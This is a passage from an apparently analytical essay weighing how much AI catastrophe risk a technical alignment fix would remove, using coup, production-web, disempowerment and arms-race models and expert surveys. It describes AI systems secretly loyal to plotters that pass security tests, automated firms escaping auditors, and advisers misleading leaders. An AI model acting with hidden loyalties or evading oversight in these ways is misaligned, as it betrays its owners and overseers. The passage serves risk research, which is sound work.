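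In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe adaptation as reducing the harm that an AI ability does at a given level of spread. They see it as a complement to restrictions, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment as one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected. But resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for being good at this.

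### Seizing power without followers

Refusals, monitors and locks all depend on the developer wanting to stop the harm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what could happen when the developer doesn't. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-enabled coups*, describes how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

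Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize control of the Soviet Union wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Machines that obeyed whoever gave the order would have carried it out.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check. In one, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Human soldiers are also supposed to obey, but they have consciences and a duty to disobey some orders. An obedient AI system would have no equivalent unless somebody built one in.

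The people who build an AI system could also train it to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its official owner. Military robots trained this way could pass their security tests and later support a coup. A secretly loyal system that helped with AI research could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

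Finally, a few people inside an AI company or a government could have exclusive access to systems far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff that would never resign or talk to a journalist. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, their lead could grow until no rival could resist them.

Alignment relates differently to each of these. An AI that is openly loyal to a leader is intent-aligned, with the leader as its operator. A secretly loyal robot is aligned with the plotter but not with the army, so a reliable way to find out what a model is really trying to do could expose it. Exclusive access would be dangerous even if every system did exactly what its lawful owner wanted.

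Solving alignment might also encourage plotters. A comment below the announcement of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who attempt such a coup have to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system could take power for itself. A perfect alignment method would remove that deterrent. In the earlier invented example, misuse risk would have to rise from 10 to 28 per cent to cancel the whole benefit of a perfect fix for accidents, but a smaller rise would still cancel part of it.

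Some of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose are technical. Developers can audit models for secret loyalties, secure them against tampering, and train them to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, including the company's chief executive. Such a model would put the law or published rules above any one person's orders. Better alignment methods would make it more dependable, but they would do the same for a model loyal to one person, so someone independent has to check which kind the company has built.

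The other remedies concern who controls the technology. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent parties have access to the most capable systems, that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no individual be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They advise against merging development into one project unless other risks make that necessary. Leaders might accept such limits now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to attempt a coup.

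Agreeing on who sets the limits is already difficult. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), although a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Making Claude better at following restrictions could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whose restrictions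 it should follow.

Researchers disagree about how much of the total risk comes from such power grabs. Martin gives a permanent, expanding totalitarian state a low plausibility rating, because totalitarian states are rare and a milder authoritarianism seems more likely and less durable. Martin considers war the greater threat, though Martin's ratings rest on intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor list power concentration among the large systemic harms of AI. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential but deserve more attention than takeover by a misaligned AI. Bengio now considers a worldwide dictatorship more likely than loss of control.

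Measures against terrorists can make a coup easier. Martin warns that surveillance introduced to stop dangerous individuals may expand into a tool of repression. Licensing that kept the most dangerous models from the public would leave a few companies and officials with exclusive access, which worries Davidson and colleagues. But publishing those models would give terrorists access too.

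## Structural harm: when no single person or system is at fault

Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, structural risk is harm that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. Aligning a system therefore cannot prevent structural harm, and any harm that alignment would prevent does not count as structural. Someone who doubts unified solutions could win the argument by relying on this definition, without examining any scenarios.

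Supporters of alignment can also settle the question by definition. If they call an AI aligned only when it does what is best for humanity, then any disaster proves that the AI involved was misaligned, and alignment prevents every disaster. Both arguments depend only on how alignment is defined. With intent alignment in Christiano's sense, where an AI tries to do what its operator wants, how much harm alignment would prevent depends on facts about people and institutions.

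The definition also concerns a change to one system, whereas a unified solution is supposed to change many. A harm might survive the alignment of any one AI system but disappear once all of them were aligned, just as vaccinating one person does almost nothing to stop an epidemic that vaccinating everyone can end. A fairer test is to ask whether the harm would still happen if every AI system in the world were perfectly intent-aligned with its operator.

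Some harms would clearly persist even if every AI system were aligned. In a story by Critch and Russell, scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about people from free and purchasable data, and employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests feeds back into the data, and the predictions come true. The algorithm already does what the employers and the police ask of it, so aligning every copy would not prevent the harm.

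That would be a serious injustice, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival in the way that weakened nuclear deterrence, a runaway automated economy or a gradual loss of human influence might.

### Nuclear deterrence

Two nuclear powers can deter each other as long as each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. They protect this ability by hardening some weapons against attack and hiding others (Kilian, 2024, *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*). AI could weaken both protections. *Against racing to AGI* warns of surveillance that exposes hidden missiles and submarines, and of autonomous weapons that could very quickly attack command centres and the nuclear weapons themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also considers a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived. Kilian points out that deterrence could collapse if a country's rivals merely suspect that it can prevent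 retaliation, even if it can't.

Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack would do 100 units of damage to a country. While both arsenals are secure, striking first also brings 100 units of damage, because the other side retaliates in full, so neither side gains by it. If AI surveillance then locates most of the rival's launchers, the expected damage from striking first might fall to 40. A government that puts the chance of being attacked above 40 per cent would now expect less damage if it attacked. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each government's fear gives the other a reason to raise its estimate. In a crisis, both estimates could rise from 10 per cent to above 40 without either government wanting a war.

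Countries can make their weapons harder to find, but only slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI sped up science enough, a rival might discover ways to defeat these submarines faster than shipyards could modify them.

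Alignment could help prevent a war that starts because leaders rely on AI advice during a crisis, though it has nothing to correct in the surveillance itself. A misaligned adviser might exaggerate a threat or tell leaders what they want to hear, and an aligned one would not. The best argument for alignment is that neither government wants the war, so an AI that served either of them faithfully would look for a way to avoid it.

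But honest advice could also start the war. Once both governments put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, a truthful adviser would have to report that striking first has lower expected losses. It could give better advice only if there were another option, such as an agreement that both sides could check.

Alignment might even add to the pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that leaders may take preventive action if they expect a rival to gain a monopoly on power through AI. They might be more afraid of a superintelligence that reliably obeyed their rival than of one its makers didn't trust enough to use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said in 2019 that the scenario's plausibility remained to be seen, and it is still uncertain. If it is plausible, though, alignment would remove very little of the risk.

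### The production web

In Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario, competing companies sell AI "management assistants" that recommend profitable decisions, and managers find that the software can do nearly all of their job. Other versions take over engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Productivity rises sharply, prices fall, and some workers who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

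Fully automated companies make deals faster, and they prefer to deal with one another. Companies that keep human workers can't match their prices and fall behind. Eventually, automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need, so they no longer depend on anyone else. Their objectives are a mix of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders.

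Auditors can't follow what these companies are doing, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they already rely on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run short.

Critch had earlier collected several stories of this kind in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In these stories humanity dies out, although no single human or automated agent causes it. A "robust agent-agnostic process" leads to much the same result whichever people or companies take part. Here the process is competitive pressure to produce. If one company refused to automate, another would take its place.

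Perfect alignment would nevertheless prevent several steps in the story. Aligned software would tell the board what it was doing and stop when told to. It could also automate the company completely, join the network and produce as efficiently as any competitor without using up the air its owners breathe, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Seen this way, the production web is an ordinary misalignment story involving many misaligned systems, and the fault lies in the objectives that the software picked up from its human models.

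Defenders of the story reply that competition favours companies that aim only to acquire more. Of two automated companies of equal size, one might reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends part of its income on people and grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the second company's share of their combined wealth would have fallen from 50 to 29 per cent, but it would be about 5,500 times as rich as when it started. Falling behind would therefore do its owners little harm unless the two companies were competing for something that can't grow, such as farmland, and the richer one could outbid them.

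Pollution is a bigger problem for the argument that alignment is enough. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI system that serves the company's owner perfectly. Each company can adopt a process that would earn its owner $10 million and do $50 million of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 owners. Each owner bears only $50,000 of the damage from their own company, so each gains by going ahead. If all of them go ahead, each earns $10 million and suffers $50 million of damage.

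Alignment would therefore keep the story's companies under human control, but it would leave a pollution problem. Societies have sometimes solved such problems by law, but Critch and Russell are less hopeful. They compare the automated companies to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, and they expect an AI industry to be able to act much faster than oil companies. Still, people who could get truthful answers from the companies' software would have a far better chance of regulating the companies than the people in the story.

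### Gradual disempowerment

Aligned companies would serve their owners' interests, but most people own very little of any company. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how these people could lose their influence over the world without any AI system rebelling. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this idea, called gradual disempowerment, with older accounts in which AI seizes control suddenly.

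The process starts when employers replace workers with cheaper AI. Governments then collect more of their revenue from automated businesses and less from wages. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to ensure they are represented. For example, a government could wait out a general strike if taxes on wages provided a twentieth of its revenue, whereas the same strike would be a disaster if they provided half. AI also gives the state much more influence over culture and opinion, so people may find it harder to organise against these changes, each of which makes the others easier.

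Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. They think it could end in human extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish and might have no way to insist on their share.

Kilian's work adds a mechanism that operates inside institutions. Intelligence agencies collect far more data than their analysts can read, so they have a strong incentive to let AI choose what deserves attention. The AI's choices shape the analysts' reports, the AI learns partly from those reports, and the range of possibilities people consider narrows. Eventually it may be hard to tell whether the government or the AI is setting the agency's priorities. This can happen even with an aligned system, because the system is built to be useful and each analyst who defers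 to it has a good reason to.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the most direct defence of alignment. It disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, and aligned AI might be better on every count, so handing decisions over could increase people's effective control of events. The post also suggests that people could respond to the problems as they emerge, and its guess is that these scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. On the economic side, everyone could own a share of the automated economy through an index fund, or the state could tax AI companies and distribute the money.

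These would all help people who still had some power. But an index fund has value only while a government enforces its owners' property rights, and a government that doesn't need those owners has less reason to enforce them. An aligned AI may also serve the institution that is causing the harm. It could truthfully tell a citizen that the country needs radical political reform but decline to help bring it about, because its developer has told it to stay within the law.

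Even perfect alignment today wouldn't guarantee alignment later. An obedient AI might offer to build its owner a successor that would earn far more money but have only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner afraid of falling behind could accept. After seven such upgrades, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below one half.

The theory of gradual disempowerment also has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that accounts of it assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could instead cause a political revolt or an economic crisis that slowed AI down, and either would come while people still had votes and savings. Aligned AI would make such an early response easier, but it can't give institutions a motive to keep responding to people they no longer need. Laws that give people a lasting claim on AI's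 output would therefore be much easier to pass before most of them lose their jobs than after.

### Racing on the strength of better safety

In these three cases, alignment mostly helps somewhat or not at all. It could also increase structural risk if people respond to safer technology by taking greater risks with it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that each want to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge has three levels, and in each period the state has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to wait or to use the technology, and which version to use. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but it understands weaker versions better, so they are less likely to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, which gives both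 states a reason to wait if each can trust the other to wait too.

Stafford and colleagues assign both states a loss of 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the state that wins the race loses nothing, and the other loses some amount between 0 and 1, which they call enmity. They suggest that Britain would hardly risk a disaster to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might.

A much simpler version, with one state making one decision, is enough to show how safety research can backfire. (The numbers are invented.) A cautious version of the technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 per cent chance of losing the race. A powerful version has only a 10 per cent chance of losing, and its disaster risk depends on how much safety research people have done. The expected cost of either version is its disaster risk plus enmity times its chance of losing. The state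 therefore chooses the powerful version when:

disaster risk of the powerful version < 5% + 30% × enmity

The state switches when the risk drops below 14 per cent under moderate enmity (0.3), or below 23 per cent under high enmity (0.6). The table gives the disaster risk that results from the state's choice.

| Disaster risk of the powerful version | Moderate enmity | High enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% (cautious version) | 5% (cautious version) |
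| 20% | 5% (cautious version) | 20% (powerful version) |
| 12% | 12% (powerful version) | 12% (powerful version) |
| 4% | 4% (powerful version) | 4% (powerful version) |

Research that cuts the powerful version's risk from 20 to 12 per cent more than doubles the danger when enmity is moderate, because the state was using the cautious version and now feels safe enough to switch. When enmity is high, the same research reduces the danger, because the state was already using the powerful version. A breakthrough that cuts the risk to 4 per cent reduces the danger in both cases.

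Making the powerful version safer raises total risk if it persuades a state to switch from the cautious version while the powerful one is still more dangerous. It lowers total risk if the state would have used the powerful version anyway, or if the improvement makes that version safer than the cautious one. Economists call taking more risk in response to a smaller danger "risk compensation".

The full model has the same pattern, but one state's gamble also puts pressure on the other. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version's disaster risk is above about 20 per cent, both states hold back at first, and they use a weaker version if the state behind catches up. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the state behind holds back. Below 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they can build. A modest safety improvement that cut the risk from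 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to stop holding back.

In the model, safety research works more reliably between bitter enemies because they have less caution left to lose. But higher enmity never makes a disaster less likely, so this is not a reason to favor enmity.

The danger also depends on how close the competitors are and how much a lead helps. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a competitor far behind probably won't cut corners on safety, whereas a hostile one that is only somewhat behind may gamble, then become more careful if it catches up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Many people expect a small lead to matter that much in an AI race.

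With risk compensation, even a perfect alignment method can increase total risk, because misalignment is only one way for such a technology to cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also include theft by criminals or terrorists, and changes that tempt states to escalate a conflict. In the moderate case, if misalignment accounts for 12 of the powerful version's 20 percentage points of risk and 3 of the cautious version's 5, a perfect alignment method cuts their risks to 8 and 2 per cent. The state then switches from the cautious version to the powerful one, and its total risk rises from 5 to 8 per cent. With high enmity, the state would already be using the powerful version, so the same method would cut its risk from 20 to 8 per cent.

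The model proves that safety improvements can backfire, which many people would not have guessed, but its numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that states know the risks they are taking and that both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. The model also doesn't establish whether structural risk would rise enough to cancel out a good fix for accidents. In the earlier invented example, it had to rise from 15 to 32 per cent to do so.

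Fully autonomous weapons are a plausible real case. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in reliability might be just enough to change their minds.

### Making caution cheaper and promises checkable

The same arithmetic shows how technical work could help. If researchers cut the cautious version's chance of losing from 40 to 15 per cent, a state with moderate enmity would stay with it unless the powerful version's disaster risk fell below 6.5 per cent, or 8 per cent for a state with high enmity. Both states would then choose the cautious version when the powerful one carries a 12 per cent risk, so the danger would be 5 per cent instead of 12. Stafford and colleagues recommend this kind of work in some situations, along with holding back small safety advances until they add up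 to a large one. An alignment method that made modest AI systems more useful would have the same effect, but one that worked only on the most powerful systems might encourage people to build them.

Technical methods can also support agreements. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an international norm needs: a shared understanding of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to detect when someone crosses them, and the political means to punish those who do. Engineers can supply the monitoring, without which a government that wanted to slow down would have to trust its rivals' word.

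*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how states could use safeguards built into AI hardware to assure each other that their AI projects would not upset the balance of power. A more limited guarantee would allow the balance to shift but rule out work that threatened anyone's nuclear deterrent. If this worked, it would address the deterrence problem more directly than alignment could, by giving frightened governments evidence that they could safely wait. The limited guarantee sounds easier to agree on but may be harder to check, because a chip can count calculations much more easily than it can recognise that they are being used to search for submarines.

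Sharing knowledge can help as well. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing information about capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, so more openness doesn't always reduce it.

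Critch and Russell want regulators who can see how the automated companies in the production web interact, because auditing companies one at a time would miss the pattern. They compare the problem to lead in food. Nobody can detect the harm from one meal, but small amounts add up, so the United States has an agency that tests food for everyone. They suggest that large users of computing power should have to report what they use it for, as companies already do for money and controlled substances. Aligned software would make those reports much more trustworthy, which may be alignment's most useful contribution to governance. A regulator could question the systems directly if the law required their owners to let them answer.

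Kilian's account of feedback loops gives a reason to think these benefits could be large. It traces structural risk to trust, power and incentives, which affect one another in cycles. For example, China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased American distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips, which created a black market and encouraged China to build up its own chip industry. This gave each side more reason to distrust the other. A reliable way to check promises could start a similar cycle in the other direction, in which a little trust makes the next agreement easier. Kilian's diagrams show which way the influences run but not how strong they are, so we can't use them to judge whether better monitoring would outweigh the temptation to race.

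A technical solution can reduce risk only to the extent that developers adopt it. As Shah and colleagues point out, restraint by most developers may not accomplish much if an incautious one races ahead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear policy as a template for AI, but the nuclear record is mixed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a case in which hostile states held off a destabilising technology, at least for a while. The treaty, signed in 1972, limited missile defences so that each superpower could still retaliate, and both could check compliance by satellite. The United States withdrew in 2002, even though satellite monitoring had improved since the signing.

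## Estimates of how much of the risk is technical failure

The coverage formula requires a probability for each kind of catastrophe. Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past cases, so they have to come from the judgement of people who study AI risk, who disagree a great deal. Some think misaligned AI could well take over within a few years. Others expect to solve misalignment, or to get past it, and worry more about what people will do with AI that obeys them.

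The best-known figures don't divide the risk by cause. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10 to 20 per cent. Axios explains that "doom" is a catch-all that includes bad actors with AI-designed weapons as well as systems that escape human control, so someone who answers 20 per cent might attribute 19 of those points to misalignment or only five.

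### A survey question close to coverage

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, two university research centres and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group where Bensinger worked. He received 44 replies and reported them in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021).

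For both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. When the cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research, the median answer was 20 per cent and the mean was about 30 per cent. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, the median was 30 per cent and the mean was about 40 per cent.

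The question about unintended behaviour roughly matches accident risk. The question about research compares our world with one that is as similar as possible, except that 10,000 well-coordinated researchers had worked on technical safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built AGI. Each answer is therefore an estimate of how much risk that effort would remove, which is close to the drop in total risk that the coverage formula calculates. Bensinger did not ask for total risk, however, so the replies can't be turned into coverage.

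If technical research reduces only the risk from unintended behaviour, dividing a respondent's answer about research by their answer about unintended behaviour gives the share of that risk they thought research could remove. The table shows this share for six respondents who explained their answers.

| Too little research | Unintended behaviour | Ratio | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 22% | Technical research is necessary, but much else is needed too |
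| 26% | 66% | 39% | Developers may apply a solution badly or not at all; competition may punish safe AI; alignment may be impossible |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | Work on deployment is very important and isn't technical research |
| 15% | 30% | 50% | The people who build AGI may ignore the researchers' blueprint |
| 25% | 30% | 83% | A world patient enough to do so much research could remove most of the risk |
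| 10% | 5% | 200% | So much research might also fix failures of coordination |

The respondent who answered 20 and 90 per cent thought that AI would almost certainly go wrong in a way its makers didn't intend, and that two centuries of research would prevent less than a quarter of that risk. In the coverage formula, nearly all the risk was accident risk, but *e* times *q* was only about 0.22. Someone who saw only the 90 per cent answer would have mistaken this person for a strong believer in a technical solution.

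The 83 per cent is less encouraging than it looks. That respondent gave part of the credit to patience, since a world that waits for 200 years' worth of research has already stopped racing. The assumption behind the ratio fails for the 200 per cent, because that respondent thought a massive effort, even one limited to technical research, might also have very large helpful spillovers, such as preventing nuclear war or a runaway automated economy.

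These six are not a representative sample, and respondents read the questions in different ways. One who answered 10 and 50 per cent had included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and would have lowered the 50 to about 15 on a narrower reading. Another, who answered 98 and 96 per cent, expected developers not to care what happened but still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, because the developers would have expected something other than instant death. Without that assumption, the 96 would have been about 85.

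The answers also varied widely by employer. The mean answer for unintended behaviour was 80 per cent among respondents from MIRI and about 21 per cent among those from OpenAI. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to a claim much like the one about research. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description most closely, 11 (58 per cent) gave an answer above 10 per cent.

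### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

In the same year, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. They approached 135 people, and 75 replied.

In three of the five scenarios, misaligned AI takes control of the future. A single system might quickly become capable of dominating the world, many systems might accidentally acquire a drive for influence, or systems might pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The other two scenarios are deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

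Each of the five scenarios had a median between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other" had 20 per cent. Yet the median for the three misalignment scenarios combined was 50 per cent, more than the sum of their separate medians. This happens when people disagree about which scenario is likely. Suppose three researchers each give 40 per cent to a different scenario and 5 per cent to each of the other two. Each scenario then has a median of 5 per cent, although every researcher gives the three a total of 50 per cent.

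Respondents disagreed widely about how likely each scenario was. Every scenario was given a probability of 70 per cent or more by at least one respondent, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. They also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In 2021 these researchers probably attributed about half of existential risk from AI to misalignment. A perfect alignment method could remove somewhat more than that, because some of the "other" scenarios, most of which had never been described publicly, might also have involved misalignment. It could also remove less, since a world saved from a misaligned AI could still be destroyed by a war. Most respondents (69 per cent) had become less worried about a single dominating system since they entered the field, perhaps only because they now expected something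 else to go wrong sooner.

### Why one survey can't be subtracted from the other

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 23 per cent. Bensinger's figures for unintended behaviour alone were higher, with a median of 30 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent. Subtracting Bensinger's figures from these totals therefore cannot give the risk from everything else, because the result would be negative.

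The gap is partly because different people answered the two surveys. MIRI supplied five of the 27 respondents who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but only one of 43 in the other survey, which also reached more people at policy institutes. MIRI staff don't account for the whole gap, though, because the median for unintended behaviour was still 26 per cent without them and the people who gave no affiliation.

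The wording may explain more. Bensinger asked about a future drastically worse than it could have been, which sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though both surveys meant nearly the same thing. Under his wording, even a good future might count if it fell far short of the best possible one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition covered any catastrophe that better decisions about AI would have avoided. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in a world that never built AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. The researchers confirmed they had meant to include such cases but admitted their instructions did not make this clear.

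The answer format could also have affected the results. Bensinger let people write any number. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list with 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they record what a small field believed before most of the evidence about modern AI systems existed. Their most lasting finding is probably that full-time researchers disagreed as much about the causes of the risk as about the total level of risk.

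### What the 2026 summit measured

A more recent survey went to people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February, the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The organisers did not ask how much of this risk came from misaligned AI.

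Respondents rated whether the field should put more or less effort into different risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by humans had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. When respondents could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21 per cent would have chosen it. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States were among the most popular choices.

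Respondents could give these answers and still think misalignment is the larger danger, because the value of extra work on a problem depends on how many people already work on it as well as on the size of the risk. As an invented example, suppose misalignment carries a 20 per cent risk and has 1,000 people working on it, while human takeover carries a 5 per cent risk and has 50. Suppose also that each doubling of the workforce on a problem removes a tenth of its risk. Another 1,000 people would cut the misalignment risk by two percentage points, and another 50 would cut the takeover risk by half a point. Each new person would therefore do five times as much good by working on human takeover, although misalignment is four times as dangerous. One respondent explained that all the problems were extremely important and that their own answers mainly reflected how neglected each problem was.

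Critics also objected to how the organisers had chosen and informed the respondents. One complained of an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle that promoted human takeover as a priority, and then polled them. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that some people had answered after reading the memos, but thought many had probably answered before, and pointed out that attendees' own votes had pushed several of those memos to the top.

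Another critic said the survey might have missed groups with distinct views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. Having too few respondents from MIRI would be a serious gap in a survey about misalignment, because the views of MIRI staff were so far from everyone else's in 2021. The survey is good evidence that many influential people in one part of the field thought human takeover had been neglected, but not of how likely they thought it was.

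### Surviving the first AGI

In 2024 Andrew Critch, whose work with Russell includes the accountability tree and the production web, gave separate estimates for two routes to extinction. Critch put the chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result at about 35 per cent. Critch gave a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would die out later and more slowly, with people gradually handing the economy over to machines and then dying from pollution, lack of resources or war. That left a 15 per cent chance of survival.

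Critch thinks the later danger remains even if AI is obedient, because some people would accept human extinction. They might be short-sighted, care only about their own goals, or see machines as worthy successors. Critch calls these attitudes successionism and expects 1 to 10 per cent of humanity to go along with it. He estimates the same range for AI developers, based on conversations with hundreds of them. Obedient machines could help this minority build an economy that did not need anyone else.

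The early danger makes up 35 of the 85 points, or 41 per cent of the risk. But Critch counts the later danger only in futures that escape the early one, so its probability once humanity has survived the first AGI systems is 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77 per cent. Critch does not calculate the effect of a technical solution, but these figures imply one. If a perfect fix removed all early loss of control, and the futures it spared faced the same later danger as the rest, total risk would fall only from 85 to about 77 per cent.

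Out of 1,000 futures, 350 would have ended in an early loss of control without the fix. The fix would prevent that in all 350, but about 269 of them would later end in the slower extinction, leaving about 81 that survive. The method would therefore have a coverage of less than 10 per cent, even though early loss of control is the first cause of 41 per cent of catastrophes.

The assumption about the spared futures matters a lot. If the same method also halved the later danger, perhaps because honest AI systems warned people in time, total risk would fall to about 38 per cent and coverage would rise to 55 per cent. So on Critch's estimate, a unified solution could remove much of the risk, but most of its value would have to come from its effects after control was secure.

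Critch's estimate of 50 per cent is hard to accept without more argument. As one reader replied, people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and in a slow process they would have years of help from AI in understanding where it was leading. Another reader doubted that the process would be slow, since any technology able to run a whole economy without people could probably kill them quickly, by accident or by design. Critch answered that humans must keep real economic power for as long as they want to survive, which requires industries that exist to serve people. Critch had already co-founded a healthcare company, partly for that reason.

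### Bengio's forecast depends on Bengio's solution

Yoshua Bengio also places more of the risk with people than with misaligned machines, although he gives no percentages. Wiblin's written summary of the 2026 interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), reports that Bengio now thinks catastrophic misuse and power concentration may be more likely than accidental loss of control. The transcript published by 80,000 Hours confirms only part of this. Bengio compared loss of control only with the danger that a small group uses AI to build a dictatorship that eventually becomes worldwide. He did not say that terrorism or other kinds of misuse had become more likely than loss of control.

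He said his view had changed because he now saw Scientist AI, his method for training an honest predictor, as a path to avoiding loss of control, "at least unintended loss of control". He made an exception for cases where someone who wants AI to replace humanity removes the safeguards or tells a system to fend for itself. Such a person is the successionist Critch describes, and the outcome would be as bad as any accident.

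Bengio's ranking already includes his hopes for a technical solution, so it is a poor guide to how useful that solution would be. Suppose that without any new method the risk of losing control is 20 per cent and the risk of dictatorship is 15 per cent. Someone who expects a method to prevent half of the losses of control would forecast 10 per cent for that risk and rank dictatorship first. This new ranking would not show that alignment matters less, because it assumes that the method removes half of what had been the larger risk.

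The ranking could also change back if the method fails or developers don't adopt it. One reader of the interview argued that in a war, an AI that tells soldiers where to aim would lose to one that aims and fires by itself, and that the same would be true in business. Another imagined a Scientist AI reporting that a plan to build superintelligence had an 88.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and expected developers to go ahead anyway because someone more reckless might get there first. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that leading companies have the money to try a different approach but are so absorbed in competition that they struggle to give it attention.

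### Those who expect misaligned AI to take over

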